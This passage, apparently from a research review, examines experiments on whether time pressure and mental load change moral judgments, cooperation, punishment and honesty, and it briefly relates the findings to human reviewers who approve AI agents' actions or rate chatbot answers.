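The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the deadline had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

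Tinghög and colleagues conclude that time pressure had no general effect, and the average supports them. But hurried people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, the opposite of what Greene predicted, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily as chance. Random answering could explain this result, but not the result for the switch dilemma as well. If 29% of the hurried people had answered at random, approval of the push would have risen from 15% to 25%, as it did, but approval of the switch would have fallen from 59% to 56%. It rose to 66%.

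The lifeboat result may have arisen because some hurried participants missed a detail. The dilemma is about 130 words long, and readers learn near the end that the injured person will die in any case. Suter and Hertwig's students needed 27 or 28 seconds just to read a dilemma, so a 35-second limit that includes reading leaves little time to decide. When a later version of the lifeboat dilemma left out the injured person's certain death, only about 20% of students approved, compared with 71% for the original. If one hurried reader in ten had missed that detail, approval would have fallen by about five points, which is the drop that Tinghög and colleagues found. Nobody tested this explanation, but a deadline can change what people know about a case without changing their values.

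Another 311 students took part in an experiment on load. In the first round, the load group had to ignore words that appeared during a seven-minute silent video before they saw the dilemmas, so this round tested tiredness more than load. In the second, the load group had to remember seven-digit numbers while answering, and the control group had to remember easy numbers such as 112. Over both rounds, the load groups approved of 46.0% of the sacrifices and the control groups approved of 50.7%. Greene's theory predicts a difference in this direction, but with this many people it could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The change to the lifeboat dilemma had a far larger effect. Approval in the load groups fell from 73% in the first round to 23% in the second, so people responded to a morally relevant fact even while remembering seven digits.

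In 2018 Cova and colleagues repeated the 2008 load experiment as part of a project to check well-known findings in experimental philosophy. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports that Cova's team tested 85 people and did not reproduce the original result (p = 0.27). A sample that small could miss a real effect, so the failure weakens the case for the 2008 finding without refuting it. Cova's team also repeated an experiment in which people answered trick arithmetic questions before judging a dilemma, to put them in a reflective mood. The original study, with 91 people, found that this made people's judgments more utilitarian. The repeat, with 297 people, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance.

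### Combining the experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, covers 44 articles that report 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. The studies used four methods to make people think less or more:

- a task that occupies working memory during the judgment (cognitive load)
- tiring or stressful experiences beforehand, such as lost sleep (ego depletion)
- instructions to answer intuitively or reflectively, or exercises that put people in one frame of mind (induction)
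- deadlines or enforced delays (time restriction)

Studies report their results on different scales, so the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ is the average utilitarian score of the people with more opportunity to think, $\bar{x}_2$ is the average of those with less, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. The factor in brackets is slightly below 1 and is there because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. A positive $g$ supports Greene's theory. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

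The pooled result was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and p = 0.057. If half of the hurried people approved of a sacrifice, a g of 0.06 would mean that about 53% of unhurried people did, and the top of the interval would mean only about 55%. The 8-second limit in Suter and Hertwig's experiment had an effect of about 0.65 on the top-row dilemmas, more than ten times the pooled average.

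The results varied much more than chance would explain. Q, a standard measure of variation, was 433. It would have been about 108 if every experiment had measured the same true effect and differed only through sampling error. The true effects behind the average of 0.06 were therefore probably quite different, and some may have been well above zero or below it.

### Correcting for missing studies

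The average also depends on which studies were published. Small experiments are easier to publish when their results are striking, and researchers may not submit results that contradict a popular theory. Both tendencies would push the average up.

Analysts look for this with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones should scatter evenly to both sides lower down, forming an upside-down funnel. Here, small studies that contradict Greene's theory were almost absent, and a formal test confirmed the asymmetry (p = 0.001).

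The trim-and-fill method estimates what the average would have been with the missing studies included:

1. Remove the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical.
2. Calculate the center of the remaining studies.
3. Put the removed studies back, and add an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side of that center.
4. Calculate the average again.

This added 17 imaginary results and lowered the pooled effect to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A different correction, PET-PEESE, gave −0.11, which would mean haste makes people slightly more utilitarian, but that method tends to overcorrect. Neither method can separate missing studies from other causes of a lopsided plot. For example, small laboratory experiments might have larger effects because experimenters control the conditions better than in a big online survey.

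Unpublished work offers a more direct check. The 12 results from unpublished sources averaged −0.05, while those from peer-reviewed articles averaged 0.08. One unpublished source, the Harvard master's thesis *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Houston, 2010), describes four online experiments with almost 700 people in total, more than eight times as many as in the 2008 experiment.

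### Measuring the two inclinations separately

A person who refuses to push the man may feel strongly about harming him or may care little about the five workmen. A single yes-or-no answer does not show which, and adding more participants would not fix this. Process dissociation is meant to separate the two explanations by adding dilemmas in which the harm would do more damage than it prevents. In one pair, participants judge whether it is acceptable to torture someone to stop a bomb from exploding, and whether it is acceptable to torture someone to stop them from vandalizing a bus stop. Aversion to causing harm and concern for the overall outcome both count against torture in the bus-stop case, but they conflict in the bomb case.

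The method assumes that a person's concern for consequences decides the answer with probability $U$. When it does not, an aversion to harm decides with probability $D$. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. So a person rejects harm in pointless cases like the bus stop with probability $R_p = U + (1-U)D$, and in conflict cases like the bomb with probability $R_c = (1-U)D$. It follows that

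$$U = R_p - R_c, \qquad D = \frac{R_c}{1-U}$$

Suppose a person rejects 90% of the harms in pointless cases and 60% in conflict cases, so $U$ is 0.30 and $D$ is about 0.86. Under load, she rejects only 80% in pointless cases but still 60% in conflict cases, so $U$ falls to 0.20 and $D$ to 0.75. Both inclinations have weakened, but an experiment with only ordinary dilemmas would find no change, because the two effects cancel out in conflict cases.

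The meta-analysis pooled 12 studies of this kind, with 2,577 people. On average, $U$ was higher when people had more opportunity to think (g = 0.11, interval −0.01 to 0.23, p = 0.079). That is nearly twice the effect for ordinary dilemmas, but still small and compatible with zero.

Even a clearly positive result would be hard to interpret, because random answering also lowers $U$. If a quarter of a person's answers become random, her rejection rates in both kinds of case move a quarter of the way towards 50%, and the gap between them, which is $U$, shrinks by a quarter. A researcher would conclude that she cares less about consequences, when she is only making more mistakes. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticizes the method for assuming that people carry out each kind of moral reasoning without error, and therefore counting every mistake as a missing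 inclination.

### Defences of Greene's theory

Studies that used the most suitable dilemmas gave the theory no better support than the other studies in the meta-analysis. Greene and his colleagues recommended testing the theory only with personal dilemmas on which people disagree, so its supporters can object that many of the pooled studies used the wrong dilemmas. The average for studies with only personal dilemmas, most of which followed this advice, was 0.03. For those that used only personal dilemmas on which people disagree, the average was 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14.

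A more serious possibility is that the experimenters failed to make people think less. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, the 35-second deadline may have rushed people's reading, and the comparison group could answer as soon as the same 35 seconds were over, so neither group necessarily thought for long. Tinghög and colleagues did check whether time pressure makes people more intuitive, but they used a different task (a hypothetical gamble with jellybeans) and a 7-second limit.

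The pooled results on this point are mixed. Studies whose checks indicated that the manipulation had worked averaged 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. This favors the theory and is equivalent to approval rising from 50% to about 55%. However, the estimate is not corrected for publication bias, and these studies did not differ significantly from the others. The most common check compared response times, which can show that people answered faster but not that they thought differently. Studies that combined several methods, such as a deadline and an instruction to be intuitive, should have had the strongest effect. They averaged −0.09, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.00, which is in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

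Deadlines and mental load might also work differently, but neither had an average effect clearly different from zero on its own. Repetition, the source of approval fatigue, is not among the four methods, so the pooled results provide little evidence about how people judge permission requests after handling many in a day.

Bostyn and colleagues suggest that mental load may affect judgments by reducing people's willingness to think rather than their ability to. In three studies with 675 people in total, they found no relation between intelligence and utilitarian judgment (a correlation of −0.02). If ability were the limit, more intelligent people should have approved of more sacrifices. If they are right, the effects of load depend on how much participants care about the task, which could be one reason the effects vary so much between experiments.

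Some critics doubt that sacrificial dilemmas measure moral outlook at all. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which five professional philosophers reviewed dilemmas adapted from Greene's original ones. They found that fewer than half of the dilemmas, whether personal or impersonal, offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. Defenders of the theory could use this objection to discount the pooled result, but it would also weaken most of the evidence for the theory, which comes from the same kind of dilemma.

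People's answers to imaginary dilemmas may not predict what they do in similar real ones. In another experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe, participants had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would divert an electric shock from five mice to one. With the mice and the machine in front of them, 16% left the five to be shocked, while 34% of a separate group who only read about the situation said they would do so. This 18-point gap is much larger than the average effect of haste in the dilemma experiments.

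More broadly, Quinlan and Cohen argue that the theory is too vague to be proved wrong. It doesn't specify in advance when the emotional response occurs or how it competes with reasoning, so a researcher who finds no effect can always conclude that the response wasn't triggered. They point to an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon in which mental load made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but not to save 500. This could fit the theory if saving 500 people is so obviously better that choosing it takes little thought. It could also undermine the theory, because people responded to the larger number only when load limited their reasoning.

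### Why an average near zero can hide changed judgments

The pooled result is evidence against a general push towards refusal, but it does not show that a person gives the same answer in a hurry as she would with more time.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, time pressure raised approval in three dilemmas and lowered it in the fourth, and the overall difference was about three points. Changes can also cancel out across participants. If time pressure moved 15% of participants from approval to refusal and another 15% from refusal to approval, 30% of the judgments would have changed, but g would still be zero.

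Suter and Hertwig chose evenly divided dilemmas to leave room for answers to move either way, but random mistakes are hardest to detect when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose that half of the participants would approve after careful thought, and that a third of all participants answer at random when hurried. The share who approve stays at 50%, although one person in six now gives the opposite of their considered answer.

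Of the 109 pooled results, 86 compare people who had time to think with different people who did not. These comparisons show how the average answer changes, but not who changed their mind. To learn that, researchers have to ask the same person more than once, as in experiments that compare first and later answers to the same dilemma.

### Reasons, helping and wording

Haste may affect people's reasons more than their verdicts. In a preregistered study of 1,686 people, McHugh and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge behavior that most people condemn, in a case designed so that the usual reasons for condemning it didn't apply. Participants under mental load gave reasons less often and were more likely to admit that they had none, but they did not change their judgments more often. A distracted rater might therefore give the same label as usual but a much poorer explanation. An overseer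 who reads only the explanation could underestimate the judgment behind it.

Time pressure may push choices in a clearer direction outside life-and-death cases. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, gave 150 people in China 30 everyday situations in which they could drop an important task of their own to help someone in danger. One group had unlimited time to choose, one had 3 seconds and one had 1.9 seconds. Both groups with a deadline chose to help more often than the group without one. A second experiment varied how close the participant was to the person in need. When the two were close, participants chose to help at a similarly high rate with or without time pressure.

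The choices were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by helping, and time pressure may have pushed them towards the answer that made them look good. Participants also always pressed F to help and J to refuse. If hurried people tend to press one key more than the other, that habit would be mistaken for kindness. Switching the keys for half of the participants would have ruled this out. Cooperation games test the same idea with choices that cost participants real money.

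The wording of a dilemma affects moral judgments more, on average, than haste does. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments in which researchers described the same options either by what people would gain, such as lives saved, or by what they would lose, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave the two wordings to different people, the average effect was 0.50, on nearly the same scale as g. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.22, enough to move approval from 50% to about 60%. The corrected effect of thinking more or less was −0.02. A developer who gives people longer to answer a moral question but describes the options only by their benefits may therefore have fixed the smaller problem.

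## Experiments on cooperation, punishment and honesty under time pressure

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Their evidence came from economic games in which participants divide real money. Greene's theory of moral dilemmas links careful thought to concern for the greater good, but he and his colleagues argued that careful thought makes people selfish in these games.

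### The public goods game

In one of their experiments, college students played a public goods game in anonymous groups of four. Each player receives $4 and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. If player $i$ contributes $c_i$ dollars, she leaves with

$$4 - c_i + \frac{2}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

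For every dollar she contributes, she and the other three players each get 50 cents. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $8. If she keeps her money and the other three contribute everything, she leaves with $10 and they each leave with $6. They play only once, so nobody can reward or punish her later for her choice.

Some students had to decide within 10 seconds how much of their $4 to contribute, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding. Among the students who followed these rules, the share contributed was 15.31 percentage points higher for those who were rushed.

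Rand's explanation is the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people deal repeatedly with the same neighbors and colleagues, and cooperating usually benefits them, so many develop a habit of it. They bring this habit into the laboratory, where they can see with a moment's thought that they would earn more by keeping the money. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, people would start with a lean towards cooperation and overcome it if they had time. Time pressure would then predictably bias their choices towards cooperation.

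However, about half of the people whom Rand and colleagues told to hurry took longer than 10 seconds, and the 15.31-point figure leaves them out. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) recalculated the result with everyone included and found that the hurried students contributed 49.4% and the others 40.8%. This 8.6-point difference could have been due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.84 to 19.00. Tinghög and colleagues had already objected to the exclusions in 2013. Rand's team replied that, with everyone included, the effect was significant when they combined this experiment with a similar online experiment.

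### The 2017 replication

Bouwmeester and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance, and Rand advised on the procedure. Participants in the time-pressure group saw a countdown from 10 seconds, but 65.9% missed the limit. In the other group, only 7.5% answered too early.

| Who counts | Original difference | Difference in the replication |
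|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time rules | +15.31 points | +10.37 points |

When all participants were included, the interval ran from −2.60 to 1.86 points, and results varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain. Researchers call this an intent-to-treat analysis because it compares people by the instruction they received, whether or not they followed it. The second row compares only those who followed it.

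The second row can be large even when time pressure has no effect. For example, half of the people in a population are fast and contribute 60%, and half are slow and contribute 40%, however long they have to decide. An experimenter randomly assigns them to a group with a time limit or a group that has to wait, so both groups contribute 50% on average. The slow half of the time-pressure group misses the limit, and the experimenter drops them, which raises that group's average to 60%. Everyone in the other group manages to wait, so its average stays at 50%. The experimenter then reports a 10-point effect of time pressure.

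The false effect equals the share of the time-pressure group the experimenter drops times the gap between fast and slow people. In the replication, a gap of about 16 points would have been enough to produce the whole 10.37-point difference.

The data from the University of Copenhagen show this effect. The 107 hurried students contributed 53.5%, compared with 61.0% in the group that had to wait. But the 42 who met the time limit contributed 73.3%, so excluding the others turned a 7.5-point deficit into a 13-point advantage. The 65 who were too slow must have contributed about 41%.

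Including people who ignored the time limit dilutes its measured effect, but dilution cannot explain the replication's result. If the limit had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who met it and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points, well outside the interval. An effect of about five points among that 34.1% would still fit the data.

The people who missed the limit still hurried. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the time-pressure group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the other group took between 22 and 34. A true 10-point effect on those who complied could fit the overall result only if the limit had also made those who missed it less generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that, on Rand's theory, this would mean that those who missed the limit deliberated more than the people who had to wait. But in Copenhagen,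 those who missed the limit took about 17 seconds, compared with 27 for the students who had to wait.

People who decide quickly may contribute more for several reasons. Those with a strong preference decide sooner, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, and some may have made up their minds while reading the instructions, which had no time limit. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, found that the relation between speed and cooperation depends on how much people care about what others receive. A researcher who filters by response time to isolate a way of thinking can therefore select people with particular values instead. A developer who keeps only ratings submitted within a certain time runs the same risk.

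### When people keep to the limit

Later experimenters tried to get more people to answer within the time limit, so that there would be fewer late answers to argue about. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) reviews these attempts. Everett and colleagues gave participants extensive practice and allowed 15 seconds instead of 10, which reduced the share who were late to 2%. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Time pressure increased cooperation. Isler and colleagues gave participants similar practice and found the same.

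Almost everyone complied in these two experiments, so selection can hardly explain their results, and they are better evidence for Rand's theory than his original experiment. But Tinghög and colleagues had largely solved the selection problem in 2013 by telling participants about the time limit in advance, and they found no overall effect of time pressure on cooperation. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani charged hurried participants 30 cents for every second they spent deciding, and also found no effect. A 2020 meta-analysis of 82 cooperation experiments found that the effect was no larger in experiments with better compliance.

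Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found that time pressure made people who care about others' payoffs more cooperative and competitive people more competitive, but left self-interested people unchanged. If this is right, opposite changes can again average out to zero. The finding needs more testing, because a researcher who compares enough subgroups will find some difference by chance. A later study of a large, representative Norwegian sample tested whether the effect of time pressure on giving varied with many individual characteristics, and found little sign that it did.

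Capraro also describes an experiment by Kessler and colleagues in which the effect of time pressure depended on how much cooperation helped the other player. Time pressure increased cooperation when the benefit to the other player was less than twice the cost to the cooperator, and mostly reduced it when the benefit was more than four times the cost. Kessler and colleagues suggest that people who think longer give more weight to the total payoff. Random error could produce the same pattern. If most people defect when cooperation achieves little and most cooperate when it achieves a lot, extra errors made in haste would push the cooperation rate towards 50% in both cases.

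### Four meta-analyses and why they disagree

The pooled evidence covers the same four methods as the dilemma experiments, and researchers usually describe all four as ways to promote intuition.

| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Effect of promoting intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) | 67 studies of cooperation, 17,647 people | About +6 points on pure cooperation, or +4 with everyone counted |
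| Cooperation (2020) | 82 experiments, 29,315 people | +2.2 points, or +1.0 without six experiments on emotion |
| Altruism (2020) | 60 experiments, 12,574 people | −0.015 standard deviations |
| Capraro (2023) | Cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral dilemmas | Depends on the kind of decision |

Rand distinguished pure cooperation, in which a selfish choice always earns the most in the game, from strategic cooperation, in which generosity may earn more, depending on what the other player does. His theory predicted, and he found, that intuition raises only pure cooperation. His main analysis excluded people who had not followed instructions. Including them reduced the effect from 4.3 points to 1.3 in the studies that used time pressure.

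The 2020 meta-analysis of cooperation included all participants, as well as the 21 laboratories' results. The average effect was 2.2 points and statistically significant, but it depended on six experiments, with 7% of the data, in which researchers told participants to rely on emotion over reason. The effects in these experiments were about 15 points larger than in the time-pressure experiments. Without them, the average fell to 1.0 point (p = 0.076), and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The estimate for time pressure alone was 0.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

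People told to follow their heart may take it as a request to be nice. A deadline contains no such hint, so it may not have the same effect as telling people to go with their gut.

Rand replied in 2019 with a larger meta-analysis. He argued that his critics had wrongly excluded games in which one player responds to the other's move, as well as two field experiments in which passers-by had more or less time to return a lost glove. With these included, Capraro reports, the effect stayed positive even without the instructions about emotion. The critics had also tried adding the games, and their result did not change. Part of the dispute is therefore whether returning a glove counts as cooperation. The critics left out the glove experiments partly because the owner can't return the favor, which they took to make the act altruism.

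Any remaining effect of haste on cooperation is probably small. If it were one percentage point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

In these studies, altruism means giving with no possible return. The usual test is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The 2020 meta-analysis of dictator games and charitable donations found an average effect of −0.015 on the same kind of scale as g, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. Analysed separately, neither deadlines (−0.034) nor mental load (0.021) had a detectable effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 experiments by Rand and his colleagues found that intuition makes women more generous but not men. The larger 2020 dataset, which included most of theirs, did not support this, and its estimates were slightly negative for both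 sexes.

The researchers who assembled the larger dataset also ran an experiment designed to work even if some people's first impulse is generous and other people's is selfish. If impulse and reflection favor different choices, both kinds of people should need willpower to choose between their own interest and someone else's. They found no evidence that making such choices used up willpower.

The last row of the table is harder to compare with the others. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, the final version of Capraro's review, concludes that intuition favors self-preservation. Its pooled results suggest that people who choose intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than someone else, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so could put themselves at risk. The theory is consistent with the lack of an effect on altruism, because a dictator has nothing to fear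 from the recipient. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. According to the summary in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026), intuition makes people offer more in this game and refuse low offers more often. It also makes people less willing to harm someone directly in dilemmas.

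The dilemma finding conflicts with the 2024 meta-analysis of dilemma experiments, which found almost no effect in personal dilemmas. Capraro also devised the theory to organize existing results, so its fit with them supports it less than a successful prediction would.

### Punishing people who don't cooperate

The results on punishment are clearer. In the experiments reported in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 10 cents and the defector gained 20. If neither cooperated, neither gained or lost anything. Afterwards, participants could spend a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner. The partners were computer programs, half of which defected, but participants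 learned this only at the end.

Philippsen and colleagues call it moral punishment when someone who has cooperated punishes a partner who has not. Some people also punish indiscriminately, and the researchers estimated that tendency from how often participants punished partners after both had cooperated. They assumed that a cooperator facing a defector punishes for moral reasons with probability $P$ and otherwise punishes indiscriminately with probability $b$. The overall rate of punishment in that situation is then $R = P + (1-P)b$, which gives

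$$P = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

If participants punish 55% of defectors and 10% of fellow cooperators, for example, $P$ is 0.50.

In the first experiment, 206 people either had five seconds for each decision or had unlimited time and were advised to think carefully. Among the hurried participants, 84% always met the limit when deciding whether to punish. Time pressure reduced moral punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment (both p < 0.001). It also increased antisocial punishment, in which a defector punishes someone who cooperated. It had no clear effect on cooperation (p = 0.072).

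Random answering could explain part of this. If one decision in five becomes a coin toss, the punishment rates in the example change from 55% to 54% for defectors and from 10% to 18% for cooperators, and $P$ falls from 0.50 to 0.44. But random answers would also have lowered the estimate for antisocial punishment, and that estimate rose.

The results of the second experiment are harder to explain as mistakes. Half of the 508 participants had to wait 30 seconds and think before they could punish, while the others could act immediately. Waiting increased moral punishment but did not reduce indiscriminate punishment, which should have fallen if the extra time had only prevented mistakes. People who had to wait also cooperated less, although the wait did not apply to that decision. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that the instruction to think about punishment may have made these participants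 more deliberate in general.

In the third experiment, all 527 participants waited 30 seconds. Half had to consider whether punishing would be profitable, and the other half had to consider how fair their partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. Those who considered profit used moral punishment less. Both groups waited equally long, so the difference came from what they thought about. The direction in which extra time changes people's judgments may therefore depend on what the question leads them to consider.

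All of these effects are small. In the first experiment, the median decision about punishment took 3.5 seconds with unlimited time and 2.4 seconds under pressure, so both groups decided fairly quickly. But the same research team had earlier found that mental load also reduces moral punishment and increases indiscriminate punishment. This is one of the few cases in which deadlines and load, tested in the same game, clearly change behavior in the same direction.

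The ultimatum game seems to contradict this, since refusing a low offer also punishes an unfair partner at one's own expense, and Capraro's pooled results suggest that intuition makes refusals more common. Philippsen and colleagues reply that refusing is a single decision that expresses both a wish to punish and an unwillingness to cooperate. A person may also refuse because they can't bear to get less than the other player. The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of whether haste affects punishment, because participants decide separately whether to cooperate and whether to punish.

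### Lying for money

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 experiments in which 12,711 people could gain by lying. In a typical task, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The experimenter can't tell whether a particular person lied, but can estimate the share of liars by measuring how far the reported numbers exceed those expected from honest reports.

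Promoting intuition raised the odds of lying by 46% when the money came from something abstract, such as the research budget. If half of the people in the control groups lied, about 59% of those relying on intuition would lie. Promoting intuition had no detectable effect when the lie would cost another participant money. Köbis and colleagues suggest that in that case an impulse to be kind cancels out an impulse to take the money.

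That comparison is weaker than it looks because only 16 of the experiments had a concrete victim, the difference between the two kinds of victim fell just short of significance (p = 0.052), and the experiments differed in many other ways. Pitesa and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the victim within the same experiments. They found that intuition favored honesty when the lie would come at another participant's expense, and dishonesty when it would come at the expense of the research budget.

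There is little evidence on rushed judgments in particular. Only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure and 7 used mental load, while 30 made participants tired beforehand, a method whose effect on self-control researchers still dispute. The results also varied so much that, even with an abstract victim, Köbis and colleagues expect the effect in a given setting to range from cutting the odds of lying by more than half to multiplying them by five.

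The task may matter as much as the victim. According to Margoni and colleagues, other meta-analyses find that intuition promotes honesty when it takes people effort to work out which lie would benefit them. In such tasks, someone in a hurry may tell the truth because it comes to mind first.

Margoni and colleagues tested honesty, cooperation and giving in 537 Italian-speaking children aged 3 to 10, who had to either answer within 10 seconds or wait 10 seconds before answering. In the honesty game, telling the truth earned a child one candy and the partner three, and lying reversed the amounts. About 95% of the children under time pressure met the limit, and the researchers kept the others in the analysis, which avoids the selection problem. They combined the three behaviors into a single score for prosocial behavior. Hurried children scored higher at ages 3 and 4, but the difference had disappeared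 by ages 9 and 10, because the children who had to wait became more prosocial with age while the hurried ones stayed about the same.

The combined score does not show how much of the effect came from honesty. It also counts accepting a low offer in the ultimatum game as prosocial, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Researchers who study punishment often classify the same refusal as moral, because it penalizes unfairness. A child who accepts one candy out of four therefore scores as more prosocial, but in a study of punishment she would count as having left an unfair partner unpunished.

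## Whether people's later judgments differ from their first ones

Experiments that compare hurried people with unhurried ones cannot show how many individuals would change their minds, but they do set limits on the number. In Tinghög and colleagues' footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried people and 15% of the others approved of pushing the man. If time to think only ever turned approvals into refusals, 10% of people would answer differently with more time. But perhaps all of the 25% would come to refuse and a different 15% would come to approve, in which case 40% would answer differently. In general, if a share $p$ approves when hurried and a share $q$ approves when unhurried, the share of people whose two answers would differ lies between

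$$|p - q| \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

For the switch dilemma, the shares were 66% and 59%, so the range is 7% to 75%. A larger experiment would measure the shares more precisely but would not narrow this range.

Asking the same person twice directly measures the share of judgments that change, but people remember their first answer and may want to stick to it. Some would also change their answer even if nobody had hurried them the first time.

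### The two-response method

In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer each moral dilemma twice. In one, water is about to drown 12 people on the upper level of a damaged submarine. The participant can hit a switch that diverts the water to the lower level, where it will kill the participant's brother and three other people.

*Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning among French speakers, describes how the method works:

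1. A pattern of dots in a grid appears briefly, and the participant memorizes it.
2. The problem appears, and the participant has to answer within a strict time limit. For one type of short problem the limit was 3 seconds, about as long as it takes to read the text and click.
3. The participant picks out the memorized pattern from four options.
4. The participant answers the same problem again.

In the moral version, people first answer under a deadline while remembering a pattern, to leave as little room for deliberation as possible. They then answer again with no pattern to remember and no time limit. Because the first answer combines the deadline with the memory task, the method does not separate the effects of time pressure and mental load.

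Most people gave the same answer twice. The lecture slides *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* calculate from Bago and De Neys's data that 84.2% of final refusals had also been refusals the first time. The figure for final approvals was within half a percentage point of that, so about 16% of the answers changed.

People changed their judgments in both directions. In the first study, where most people approved of the sacrifice, about 31% of those who finally refused had first approved, while a smaller share of those who finally approved had first refused. This fits poorly with Greene's theory, which predicts that deliberation turns refusals into approvals. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) concludes that people who approve do not need to deliberate to overcome an impulse to refuse, because their first hunch is usually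 to approve.

The percentages are shares of final answers, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of people. If 60% of final answers were approvals, about 10% of all answers would have changed to approval and about 6% to refusal. Time to think would then raise the approval rate by about three or four points, even though about 16% of people changed their minds.

Haste probably doesn't explain all of the 16%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters changed 32% of their choices between chatbot answers after three days, even though they were under no more pressure the first time than the second. Those raters had to judge from scratch, while Bago and De Neys's participants answered again immediately, so the figures are not directly comparable. To isolate the effect of haste, an experimenter would need another group that answers twice without a deadline or a memory task.

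### The pull to repeat a first answer

The 16% could also be too low, because people may repeat their first answer to look consistent. Bago and De Neys tested this by comparing the final answers with those of a separate group who answered only once. In the single-answer group, 85.4% approved of the sacrifice, compared with 84.5% in the two-answer group. They took this similarity as evidence that giving a first answer had not influenced the second.

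The check is limited because it compares group averages. Suppose that, on reflection, 8% of people would move from approval to refusal and another 8% from refusal to approval. If the wish to be consistent keeps half of each group at their first answer, the share of people who change their answer falls from 16% to 8%, but the final approval rate stays the same. The check can detect a pull towards first answers only if first and considered answers differ on average. It does make it unlikely that a strong pull is hiding a large shift in one direction.

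### What people notice under mental load

Someone who quickly refuses to kill one person to save five may not have taken in that the five will die, or may have taken it in and still refuse. In three studies, Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, looked for signs of which was true. They used ordinary dilemmas like this one and reversed versions, such as killing five people to save one, which nobody has a good moral reason to accept. If refusers ignore the numbers, they should be equally confident in refusing both versions.

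They were less sure in the ordinary version, rating their confidence 0.63 points lower on average on a seven-point scale. Memorizing a complicated dot pattern made no detectable difference to this gap. The third study asked instead how hard the decision was and how conflicted people felt, with the same result. When Białek and De Neys combined everyone's data, a statistical comparison favored the explanation that load had no effect by a factor of at least 32. So people who refuse under load still seem to notice the lives they could save.

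The studies gave people a memory task but no deadline, and people typically took 15 to 20 seconds to read the final part of the dilemma and decide. The researchers also excluded 167 of the 650 people recruited for doing poorly on the memory task, and applied a stricter rule to the group with the harder patterns. These exclusions could have biased the results, as in the early cooperation experiments, but here the bias would have to hide an effect instead of creating one.

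Cognitive load had no consistent effect on people's verdicts. It made them less willing to sacrifice someone in the first study, which asked "Would you do it?", but had no clear effect in the other two, which asked whether the action was morally acceptable. The lecture slides quote a 2017 series of experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, who concluded that load makes people prefer inaction rather than care less about consequences. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* found nearly the opposite in dilemmas that call for action, where people under high load chose the greater good more often. The disagreement matters for AI oversight because a reviewer's inaction stops an agent that needs approval but lets an agent continue if it runs until someone overrides it.

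### Reflection and irrelevant influences

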